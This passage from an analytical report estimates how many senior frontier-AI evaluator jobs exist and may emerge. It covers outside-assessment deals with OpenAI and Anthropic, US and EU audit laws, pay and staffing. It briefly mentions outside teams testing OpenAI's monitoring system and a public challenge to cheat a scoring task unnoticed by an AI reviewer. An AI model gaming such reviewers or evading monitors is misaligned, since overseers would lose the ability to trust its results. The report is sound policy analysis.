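
OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's two reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't redact something simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

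Several safety researchers think these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team.

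OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects its relationships with outside assessors to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

The critics are right about the current terms, because an employee who could not read internal messages or talk freely to colleagues would struggle to do their job. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so the terms don't show that it has abandoned the pledge. But in its announcement, OpenAI linked the agreements to a White House accord and, as thezvi notes, did not mention what Altman had promised.

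Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed, argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". This difference affects the job count because continuous access requires a permanent team, whereas existing staff can take on a specific job between other projects. Apollo Research seems to prefer a permanent arrangement. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists a post from 1 October arguing that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to check a company's safety case.

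### How much work the agreements create

The agreements can be converted into person-years, where one person-year is the work one person does in a year. Six people working for four months do two person-years of work. The estimate below leaves out SecureBio, Faculty and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | People | Duration | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 (reported) | 12 months (assumed) | 6.0 |
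| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 (reported) | 4 months (reported) | 2.0 |
| METR at OpenAI, two assessments | 3 for each (assumed) | 3 months each (assumed) | 1.5 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 3 (assumed) | 14 weeks, including the follow-on (reported) | 0.8 |
| **Total** | | | **10.3** |

If 40% of this work is senior, the same share used earlier for independent evaluators, it amounts to about four full-time senior posts. The total of filled posts already includes these organisations' staff, so these four do not add to it. Apollo's plan to recruit researchers in the second half of 2026 predates its agreement with OpenAI by months, so its new hires may not result from the agreement.

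Standing teams at every large developer would add more jobs. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each took six full-time embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has, evaluation organizations would need 24 more people, almost as many as METR's whole technical staff. About ten of them would be senior. No agreement announced so far requires such teams.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page document encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

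The accord may still influence what companies do. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. But a company could satisfy the accord's wording with one short contract and would face no legal penalty for signing none, so an evaluator could not safely hire permanent staff because of the accord. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Her organisation wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer.

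### What the laws require

Only some of the laws that deal with outside evaluation oblige a developer to commission it.

| Measure and status | Who it covers | What outsiders check | Who checks it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary, under a binding law) | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | The model's severe risks | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | AI Office could enforce the underlying law from August 2026 |
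| California SB 813 (law) | Independent verification organisations | Whether AI developers meet safety criteria | Organisations the state recognises | Signed September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 (law) | AI auditors | Nothing in itself, as it creates a register | Not applicable | Signed September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Large frontier developers | Probably compliance with the developer's own safety framework | Outside auditors | Annually from 2028 |
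| New York RAISE Act (law) | Large frontier developers | Apparently nothing | Not applicable | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | Developers with over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years | Whether the developer follows its framework | A competent third party | One year after enactment, then annually |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (proposed) | Developers with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | A licensed verification organisation | Within a year of the first suitable licence |

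The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but lets developers do the evaluations themselves. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires outside evaluators. Meta has refused to sign it.

The code lets a signatory skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it started looking for evaluators early but found nobody qualified. The second exception weakens the pressure that a shortage would normally put on companies to offer evaluators more.

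The code could still cover more developers than the American measures. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The demand for evaluators under the code depends on how many new models companies release, rather than on an annual schedule.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses or recognises to check whether developers meet safety criteria. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. These measures make evaluators easier to find and trust, but neither by itself makes a developer pay for an evaluation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would prefer federal law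 to require technical assessments. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using verification organisations, according to CNBC.

Illinois's SB 315 is the clearest source of binding demand for outside evaluation, because it requires annual audits from a set date. Auditors have well over a year to recruit before the first audits. Illinois passed the bill in the weeks before Congress received a comparable federal draft in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

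New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. A separate bill, published by the New York State Senate, would amend the same part of state law to cover third-party verification that developers comply with their frameworks. The bill would be largely redundant if the Act already required such checks, so the Act probably creates no audit jobs.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

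The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed plan. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the US House of Representatives in July. It contains two separate checks.

The first is an annual audit of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must get timely access to the records, systems and people it needs. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also name everyone who worked on it.

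The second check would be continuous and apply only to the largest developers. A licensed verification organisation would assess whether a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models the company uses only internally. It would report at least every six months. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

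Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every model's ability to help with biological weapons before employees can use the model. The annual auditor would check that the test took place in time and that the right person approved the result. The verification organisation would also need a senior evaluator to judge whether the test was hard enough to expose a dangerous model.

The Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by a member of Fathom, calls independent verification a "crash test" of the products. The bill would require less. Applicants for a licence must explain which benchmarks and methods they would use, so some would probably test models themselves. But they must assess the company's framework and safeguards, and a verifier might do much of that by reviewing the company's tests. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation,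 a think tank, similarly reads the bill as having verifiers judge whether a framework, if properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. Regulations written after enactment would set the minimum for an assessment.

The bill may never pass in this form. In September, Obernolte hoped it would get a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections and will take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress (2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

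State audits also affect how much work the bill would add. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new audit duties, and Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but she had not published the text a week later. Under either version, one audit might satisfy both the Illinois and federal requirements, so adding the work from the two laws together could count the same audit twice.

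Congress could also have the government do the evaluations. A bipartisan bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, normally within 30 days. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would create jobs at the agency, but perhaps none at independent evaluators.

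### From an audit duty to a number of posts

The work an annual audit creates depends on three numbers:

**person-years = developers × people per audit × months per audit ÷ 12**

If eight developers each have one audit a year, and each audit takes six people four months, the work comes to 8 × 6 × 4 ÷ 12 = 16 person-years. All three inputs are assumptions. The table shows how the total changes when each input is varied alone and when all three are varied together.

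| Input changed | Low value | Person-years | High value | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 4 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| People per audit | 3 | 8 | 10 | 27 |
| Months per audit | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| All three | 4, 3 and 2 | 2 | 12, 10 and 8 | 80 |

The number of developers is the easiest input to put an upper limit on. A count of eight would include the five companies in the previous section's estimate and three more, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Scott Franklin, a Republican supporter of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a "handful of companies", so a count of 12 would be surprising unless smaller developers grow quickly.

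The size of an audit is much harder to predict. Apollo's work at OpenAI matches the example, with six people for four months. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system with two people in three weeks, about a seventeenth as much work. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four companies in a one-month assessment window. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An audit can use fewer people if the client and the regulator accept a less thorough result.

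Sixteen person-years could also mean more than 16 posts, because auditors take holidays, train and look for new clients. If they spend two-thirds of their time on audits, the work needs 24 people. The timing of the audits matters even more. If the eight audits are spread evenly over the year, fewer than three run at once on average. If every company faces the same deadline, all eight happen together and need 48 people for four months. A firm would probably meet that peak with contractors and borrowed staff, since it would have no audits for most of them during the other eight months.

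The FRONTIER Act's second check would add to this. Suppose it covers five developers, each developer needs two reports a year, and each report takes six people four months. That comes to 5 × 2 × 6 × 4 ÷ 12 = 20 person-years, for a total of 36.

If the bill became law in mid-2027, licensing rules would be due around the end of 2027 and the first compliance audits by mid-2028. If the first verification organisation received its licence in mid-2028, the largest developers would have until mid-2029 to engage one.

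### Why many of the posts would not be senior

Much of a compliance audit is comparing records with promises. People with a background in law, accounting or quality assurance can do this once a technical expert has explained the records. The FRONTIER Act requires little more of the audit firm, which must have experience employing *or contracting with* people who understand frontier-model safety. A large accounting firm could meet that condition with a few specialists shared among several clients.

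Each audit also needs only one leader. Eight four-month audits would keep three leaders busy if the dates were staggered. Some of those leaders would not qualify as senior evaluators under the definition used in the count, because they would sign a conclusion about compliance rather than about risk.

The developers would need more staff too, but again mostly for compliance. The FRONTIER Act would require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, justify redactions, renew their registration every year and normally send the government a summary of risks from internal use every three months. Of these tasks, only assessing the risks from internal use requires senior evaluators, and the biggest companies already have people doing that work.

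Verification organisations have a stronger reason to hire senior people, because they could lose their licence if a model they verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. The exception is if they had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But they could subcontract the specialist parts of an assessment, so one biology expert might work for several of them.

If 10% of the compliance work and 25% to 40% of the verification work needs senior staff, the two checks would support seven to ten senior posts. Illinois's audits alone would support about two. These shares are assumptions, and a strict regulator could raise them.

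Some of the people best qualified for these posts may be ineligible. Before granting a licence, the government would have to determine that a verification organisation was independent of the AI industry, and the organisation would have to check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. A strict rule could exclude experienced evaluators who used to work for AI companies, such as METR's founder, just as the law increased demand for their skills. The official in charge would have 180 days after enactment to decide how strict the rule should be.

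## Pay, vacancies and why posts stay unfilled

Any auditors the new laws require will have to come from a small group of people whom AI companies also want to hire. METR advertises research posts at up to about $503,000 a year, roughly 2.6 times the top salary below senior leadership at the UK's AI Security Institute. Yet Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, says a lack of people holds her organisation back more than money does.

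### What the posts pay

| Employer and post | Date | Base pay a year, before tax | Equity | Tax and pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Member of Technical Staff | March to June 2026 | $285,548 to $503,116 (reported) | None | US federal and California tax; METR matches pension savings up to 8% of salary |
| OpenAI, Head of Preparedness | December 2025 | $555,000 (reported) | Yes, on top of base pay | US federal and state tax, on the equity as well |
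| UK AI Security Institute, below senior leaders | May 2026 | Up to £145,000, about $195,000 (reported) | None | UK income tax and national insurance; employer pension of 28.97% on part of the salary |
| EU AI Office, contract agent | July 2026 | Grade FG IV, or FG III for paralegals; less than €101,000 (inferred) | None | EU tax instead of national income tax |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2026 | Up to just under $200,000 (assumed) | None | US federal and state tax |

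Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000* specifies that the OpenAI figure is base salary. The European Commission gives only a grade for its contract posts, so the €101,000 comes from its earlier budget proposal. It is the average yearly cost of an external staff member, and a salary must be lower than that. The American government figure applies if the center follows the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. Agencies can sometimes pay specialists more, so the ceiling may be higher.

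The base salary for OpenAI's top preparedness job is only about 10% higher than for METR's best-paid research posts. Most of the difference in total pay comes from equity. If an AI company gave a senior evaluator an assumed $2m in shares, released over four years, that would add $500,000 a year, about equal to METR's highest salary. The shares may also rise in value.

The New York Times put Anthropic's value at about $4bn at the start of 2023 and reported in 2026 that it could soon reach $900bn. New share issues dilute existing holders, so an early stake would have grown less than 225-fold, but the gain would still far exceed any salary in the table. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. He called the choice "expensive". People who move into independent evaluation may therefore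 have to give up shares they already own, as well as any they might have received later.

METR's salaries are high partly because it has to match what technical staff in the San Francisco Bay Area can earn elsewhere, whether or not they have expertise in dangerous capabilities. Its advertised salary for an infrastructure engineer starts at the same $285,548 and goes up to $428,581. The top research salary is only 17% higher.

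In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which designs standards for AI audits, was seeking $13m to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year, close to the loaded cost of $450,000 assumed earlier for METR. The match is only approximate because AVERI's figure includes some costs unrelated to staff.

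### Whether METR lacks people or money

Barnes discussed the shortage with Business Insider in the summer of 2026. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that she would ideally make the team many times larger and believes METR can raise the money, but cannot find enough talent. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limits how many questions the team can study, especially about how models reason internally. He said he would be very happy if the whole field had ten times as many people.

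METR's progress report for March to June is more positive about hiring, crediting "strong interest from candidates" and donors' support for its success in recruiting researchers and other staff. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person nonprofit in April, and Business Insider counted 35 people that summer. Both numbers are probably rounded, but five more people in about four months would be respectable growth for a small organisation.

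METR has reason to present its hiring as a success in a report for donors, and to describe its team as overstretched in an interview that may attract applicants. But the two accounts are compatible. The report compares METR with what it was a few months earlier, while Barnes compares it with all the work she thinks someone should be doing. At 40% growth a year, roughly the rate estimated for METR's technical team, a tenfold increase takes almost seven years, so METR could hire well throughout and still be short of people.

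Barnes's point about money holds only for moderate growth. At $450,000 per person, a METR of 350 people would cost about $158m a year, more than twice METR's recent $71m in commitments. Unless donors gave far more, money would again limit METR's growth at some size between 35 and 350 people.

Other evaluators may have reached that limit already. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University argues that the problem is partly money, because evaluators lack a viable business model. AVERI had raised $7.5m of its $13m goal by January, enough to run at its planned size for about 14 months. Barnes thinks a rational society would spend a larger share of its AI investment on governance and evaluation. METR may be unusual in having more money than it can use to hire staff.

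### Too few qualified people, or too high a bar

People outside METR also say that qualified people are scarce. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, Irwin (2026) found that supporters of independent verification organisations worry about how to staff them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about how companies govern themselves. Training more of them may take longer than many people realise.

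Much of this concerns posts that do not exist yet. A Massachusetts bill, still under negotiation in November 2026, would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. This would take many more evaluators than Illinois's annual audits. Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are drafting a federal bill under which the government would do some of the work while independent organisations built up their staff.

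METR's president, Chris Painter, is more optimistic about supply. He told Business Insider that more AI company employees might join METR if there were a clear regulatory system, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If he is right, many of the people who could fill these posts already work for the companies METR assesses. Some of them may be doing safety work there, in which case hiring them would leave those companies with fewer safety staff.

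METR's hiring standards are also high. In its general listing for researchers, it asks for people who know what successful and unsuccessful work in frontier machine learning looks like, which is hard to learn outside an AI company. Candidates may then face a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioural interviews, and a paid trial of about two days in the office, according to METR's *Careers*. The trial used to be longer. METR's standing interest form, from January 2023, describes an ideal trial of one to four weeks, which few people with a full-time job could manage.

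OpenAI also seems to want people who need little preparation. Sam Altman warned that the new Head of Preparedness would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately", Fortune reported.

A team with about ten senior people has good reason to be selective, because few colleagues could catch a badly run test. But a high bar is hard to distinguish from a shortage, because the employer decides who counts as qualified. If METR turned away 95 of every 100 applicants, it could truthfully report both strong interest and a lack of talent.

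Some of the people METR needs to hire may not be senior evaluators. In spring 2026 it was recruiting mainly for its Evaluation Execution Stream, which improves tests and runs them on new models. METR said the stream depends much more on software engineering and research execution than on research science.

### How much pay and location explain

Low pay does not seem to be the main obstacle to filling posts. The UK institute's salary ceiling is about $90,000 below the bottom of METR's range for researchers, yet the institute has over 100 technical staff and METR has 25. The New York Times reported that many of the institute's workers had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

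Those workers are the ones who accepted, and people who refused because of the pay don't appear on the institute's staff list. The newspaper also found that recruiting was a challenge for the institute. Pay probably affects whom the institute can hire, and how long they stay, more than whether it can fill a post at all. A 25-year-old can join for a few years with little to lose, whereas an experienced researcher at an AI company may have a family, a mortgage and a large grant of unvested shares.

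METR could try to solve its hiring problem by paying more, but a rise of $100,000 for each of its estimated 42 staff would cost $4.2m a year before taxes and benefits, as much as nine posts at the assumed loaded cost. It could offer the extra money only to new recruits, but that might annoy staff who joined earlier for less. In either case, it would still have no shares to offer.

Rules about place and nationality explain more of the vacancies in Europe than pay does. Besides EU citizenship, the EU AI Office requires thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of another. An American evaluator without EU citizenship can't get one of these posts at any salary, and the UK institute's security clearance requirement excludes many of the same people.

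METR has fewer restrictions of this kind. It expects technical staff to be in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, which rules out people who can't move to California. But it can probably sponsor foreigners for H-1B work visas that are exempt from the annual cap, and so from the lottery that most companies' applicants face. METR still reports a shortage, which suggests that nationality restrictions are not the main cause.

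### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

A long-running job advertisement is weak evidence of a shortage. METR posted its researcher listing on 10 March 2026, and it was still open on 12 June, 94 days later. In roughly the same period, METR reported hiring several researchers. The listing covers all of METR's researcher posts, so it could stay open even if METR filled each one within weeks.

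Vacancies are easier to track for posts with a single holder. OpenAI announced a new Head of Preparedness little more than a month after advertising the job, whereas the European Commission took about twenty months after applications closed to announce its Lead Scientific Adviser. Pay could explain the difference, since OpenAI offered far more money, but nationality and slow procedures could explain it equally well.

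Records of what happens to applicants would be much more useful:

| Explanation | What an employer's records would show |
|---|---|
| Too few qualified people | Few applicants pass the first work test at any employer, and higher pay mostly moves evaluators from one organisation to another |
| The bar is too high | Many applicants narrowly fail, and some of them later do similar work well elsewhere |
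| Pay is too low | Candidates pass every stage, then turn down the offer and join an AI company |
| Limits of place, nationality or clearance | Good candidates are ineligible, or withdraw before they can start, and the same post fills faster when the employer relaxes the rule |

The number of applications alone would do little to explain why posts stay unfilled. A famous employer can attract hundreds of applicants and find none suitable, while a post that needs a biologist with security clearance may attract only five and still be filled well. The share of offers accepted would be more informative, because it measures how often candidates turn METR down, separately from how often METR rejects them. But a small organisation might make only ten or twenty offers a year, so two or three refusals could change the share noticeably.

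Employers could also run experiments. METR, for example, could advertise the same post with and without the requirement to work in Berkeley, and compare the number of suitable applicants to see how much the location matters. It is already looking beyond the usual candidates with a technical challenge for the audience of 3Blue1Brown, a popular mathematics channel. Entrants make a piece of code run faster or try to cheat their way to a high score without an AI reviewer noticing. If many newcomers did well and then passed METR's tests, that would be evidence against the view that suitable people barely exist.

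### New people or the same people

Filling a post helps the field less if the recruit was already doing similar work. In an online discussion of METR's effect on other safety organisations, a METR staff member claimed that only two or three current employees had worked full-time in technical AI safety before joining. The staff member takes this into account when hiring, to avoid pulling people away from other good work.

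A critic who went through METR's staff list disagreed. About half the people listed, 14 in all, had been involved in AI safety for years as research fellows, doctoral students or grantmakers. The critic thought they would probably be working on a related project if METR did not exist.

The staff member then went through the names one by one. METR had hired one person straight after an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Several had worked in policy, operations or grantmaking rather than technical research. The staff member still counted about five people as having done technical safety work, including some borderline cases and one the critic had missed, so "two or three" looks too low.

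The disagreement is mostly about who counts as new. As the critic argued, METR recruits heavily among people who already care about AI safety, but few of them had held a comparable technical job. Hiring them therefore increased the number of evaluators, even though the AI safety community gained few members. If METR recruits mostly from that community, the shortage may be of suitable people there rather than in the world at large.

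The staff member contrasted METR with Anthropic, naming about 30 people at Anthropic who had previously worked on technical safety elsewhere, 21 of them at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The list came from memory and probably has a couple of mistakes. It also covers safety research in general, so it can't show how many evaluators Anthropic hired from its rivals.

Senior hiring seems to move people between organisations more than junior hiring does, as OpenAI's recruits from Anthropic and the UK institute suggest. Doctoral graduates who join METR add to the number of evaluators, but most will need some years before they can lead an evaluation.

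### Why a market with vacancies can still be very small

An employer can have a severe staff shortage but few jobs to offer, because severity depends on the share of its posts that are empty. If METR has ten senior evaluators and money for five more, the middle estimates from earlier, a third of its senior posts are empty. A hospital group with 6,000 nursing posts and a 5% vacancy rate has a much milder shortage but 300 open jobs, sixty times as many as METR.

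Slow hiring also makes a small market look bigger than it is:

**posts open at one time = annual openings × months to fill ÷ 12**

The hypothetical organisation used earlier had 3.5 senior openings a year and took four months to fill each, so on average it had slightly more than one open at a time. If it became more selective and took a year to fill each, it would have 3.5 open. Its website would list three times as many vacancies, though it would create no more jobs than before.

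High salaries don't imply many posts either. METR pays up to $503,000 because suitable candidates have lucrative alternatives, which would be true even if it were hiring only one person.

Vacancies can persist because people usually become senior by working with senior colleagues. If we assume that each of METR's ten senior evaluators can train one newcomer at a time and that training takes two years, METR would produce at most five new senior evaluators a year, and AI companies could hire some of them away.

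But a shortage this small can also end quickly, since five good hires would fill all of METR's vacant senior posts. After that, if 15% of its 15 senior people left each year, METR would need about two replacements a year until it raised more money.

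## An estimate of the total and its growth to 2030

Adding up the four groups of employers gives about 125 filled senior posts worldwide, with a plausible range of 75 to 210. This total is inferred, mostly from assumed inputs. At the central estimate, METR's ten or so senior evaluators hold roughly one in thirteen of these posts.

### Adding up the employers

The table applies the headcount formula to each group. Where a cell holds three numbers, they are the low, middle and high values.

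| Employer | Headcount | Share doing evaluation or risk assessment | Share of those who are senior | Filled senior posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | 100 / 110 / 130 | 50% / 60% / 70% | 20% / 25% / 35% | 10 / 17 / 32 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 16 / 24 / 32 | 40% / 50% / 60% | 20% / 25% / 35% | 1 / 3 / 7 |
| Eight other national institutes | Not used | Not used | Not used | 3 / 12 / 24 |
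| EU AI Office, safety unit and scientific adviser | 36 / 38 / 40, plus the adviser | 50% / 60% / 70% | 20% / 25% / 35% | 5 / 7 / 11 |
| Ten named independent evaluators | 189 / 283 / 378 | 39% / 40% / 42% | 25% / 40% / 60% | 18 / 45 / 94 |
| About 20 other evaluators | Not used | Not used | Not used | 3 / 8 / 20 |
| Five AI companies, evaluation staff only | 62 / 113 / 219 | 100% | 25% / 33% / 50% | 15 / 38 / 110 |
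| **Sum** | | | | **55 / 130 / 298** |

Some rows are off by one because of rounding. Every share is assumed except the 100% for AI companies, whose headcounts already leave out everyone else. Employers or named sources have reported the EU figures, the UK's "over 100" and a few of the evaluators' numbers. The other headcounts are inferred or assumed.

The table counts each person under the employer that pays their salary, so the METR and Apollo Research staff embedded in AI companies appear only once, as does the Faculty team that Anthropic pays for. Some people are probably still counted twice, because the EU safety unit may include experts on loan from national institutes, and a few academics may hold part-time posts at two organisations. Subtracting an assumed three duplicates leaves a middle total of 127.

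| Employer group | Filled senior posts | Budgeted additions | New posts a year | Replacements a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institutes | 32 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| EU AI Office | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent evaluators | 53 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| AI companies | 38 | Not published | 4 | 8 |
| Overlap | −3 | | | |
| **All** | **127** | **17** | **16** | **23** |

The budgeted additions are ten posts at the UK institute, two at the new National Agentic Security Unit and five at METR. The total could be as low as 4 or as high as 29, depending mainly on how many years the money has to last. It excludes about three posts planned at the EU AI Office because they still depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

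An estimated 39 positions open each year, including both replacements for staff who leave and new posts. The estimate of replacements assumes annual turnover among senior staff of 15% at independent evaluators and 20% at the other employers. The estimate of new posts spreads the public money over three years and METR's over two, and assumes that the other evaluators and the AI companies each add four posts a year. The total would be 11 openings a year with 75 posts, no growth and 15% turnover, and 84 with 210 posts, 20% growth and 20% turnover.

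If each post takes four months to fill, about 13 are open at any one time across the world.

### Which assumption moves the total most

The next table varies one kind of input at a time, across all employers, and keeps the rest at their middle values. It varies the evaluation share at independent evaluators from 30% to 50%, because the estimate barely varies that share. The totals are before the deduction for overlap.

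| Input changed | Total with low values | Total with high values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | 93 | 185 | 92 |
| Share who are senior | 98 | 181 | 83 |
| Posts at the small institutes and lesser-known evaluators | 115 | 153 | 38 |
| Share doing evaluation | 114 | 145 | 31 |

Staff numbers matter most, and the five AI companies account for more than half of that difference. Disclosing the sizes of the evaluation teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would narrow the range more than any other disclosure.

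The senior share matters almost as much, but no employer could settle it by publishing a figure, because it depends on where to draw the line between designing an evaluation and carrying it out. Two careful people using the same staff list could easily reach shares that differ by a third.

The range of 75 to 210 comes from combining these four uncertainties as if they were independent (squaring the distances from the middle total, adding the squares and taking the square root). It is therefore narrower than the range of 55 to 298 given by simple sums.

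### Checking the total against other counts

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had "only a few hundred" staff focused on frontier AI. The middle estimates here imply about 215 evaluation staff at the institutes and evaluators for which there is a headcount, plus some at the smaller ones. The two estimates roughly agree, but they are not fully independent because both rely on the UK institute's figure of over 100 technical staff.

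Brundage and colleagues also put Apollo Research at 15 to 20 employees, below the 20 to 40 assumed here. With 18 people, Apollo would have about four senior posts instead of seven. Apollo may have grown since January, as it was recruiting in the second half of the year.

An organisation-by-organisation tally of the AI safety field, posted online in 2025, found about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. On those numbers, senior evaluators would make up about one in nine people in the field. The tally classed 100 of the technical staff as evaluators: 31 at METR, 19 at Apollo and 50 at the UK institute. The middle estimate for the same three organisations a year later is 109.

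That agreement is partly luck. The UK institute reported about 90 technical staff at around the time the tally gave it 50. A researcher at one of the listed laboratories said he would have counted 18 people there, not the tally's 10. He also objected that the tally missed everyone who does safety work at an organisation with a broader purpose. The field is therefore probably larger than 1,100, and the senior evaluators' share of it is probably smaller than one in nine.

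The tally is least helpful on AI companies. It counted 85 technical safety staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined, fewer than the 97 evaluation staff estimated here. Either the estimate is too high or the tally missed many people. A broader search suggests that the tally missed many people. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, found 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and counted security staff, people on temporary fellowships and people working on users' mental health.

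The middle estimate for the four companies is 101 evaluation staff, or 27% of Glass.ai's figure, which seems reasonable for such a wide definition. The high estimate of 189, about half of Glass.ai's figure, is hard to believe unless Glass.ai missed many people, as three of the companies claim it did. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff was materially too low, but none of the companies offered a better one.

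The companies' own publications, by contrast, suggest that companies may employ more evaluators than assumed here. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that 68% were internal. Company staff make up only about a third of the evaluation staff estimated here. But the 68% may overstate companies' share of staff, because a company can rerun the same automated test on every new model with little extra labour, and system cards leave out much of what outsiders do. The middle estimate for companies could well be about ten posts too low, but this is weak evidence for the high estimate.

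### What bank and nuclear inspectors can tell us

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) names nuclear power and banking among the industries where inspectors already work on site. Inspectorates are large mostly because they have many places to inspect, so comparing total staff would make AI evaluation look misleadingly small. The United States has about 50 nuclear power plants and 4,000 banks, but only about eight AI developers are likely to face an audit law.

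Outside the AI companies, there are about 89 senior evaluators, or 11 for each of eight developers. At that ratio, the United States would need 550 senior nuclear inspectors and 44,000 senior bank examiners. The banking figure is unrealistic because most banks are small and need only occasional visits. The number of bank examiners is therefore no reason to expect thousands of frontier evaluators, unless many more developers come under scrutiny.

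The ratio doesn't show how many evaluators one developer needs. Bank examiners work from established rules and have a legal right to see a bank's records, whereas frontier evaluators are still inventing their tests and depend on companies for access. It can also be unclear from staff totals who does the work. Before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts on the US regulator's behalf, according to Brundage and colleagues, so the manufacturer employed much of the inspection staff.

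Assessment time is a better basis for comparison with other industries than the ratio of inspectors to sites. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, while certification in aviation and nuclear safety takes months. If the same team spent three months on an assessment instead of three weeks, each model would need about four times as much work. That could create far more posts than matching another industry's ratio would.

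### Three cases for 2030

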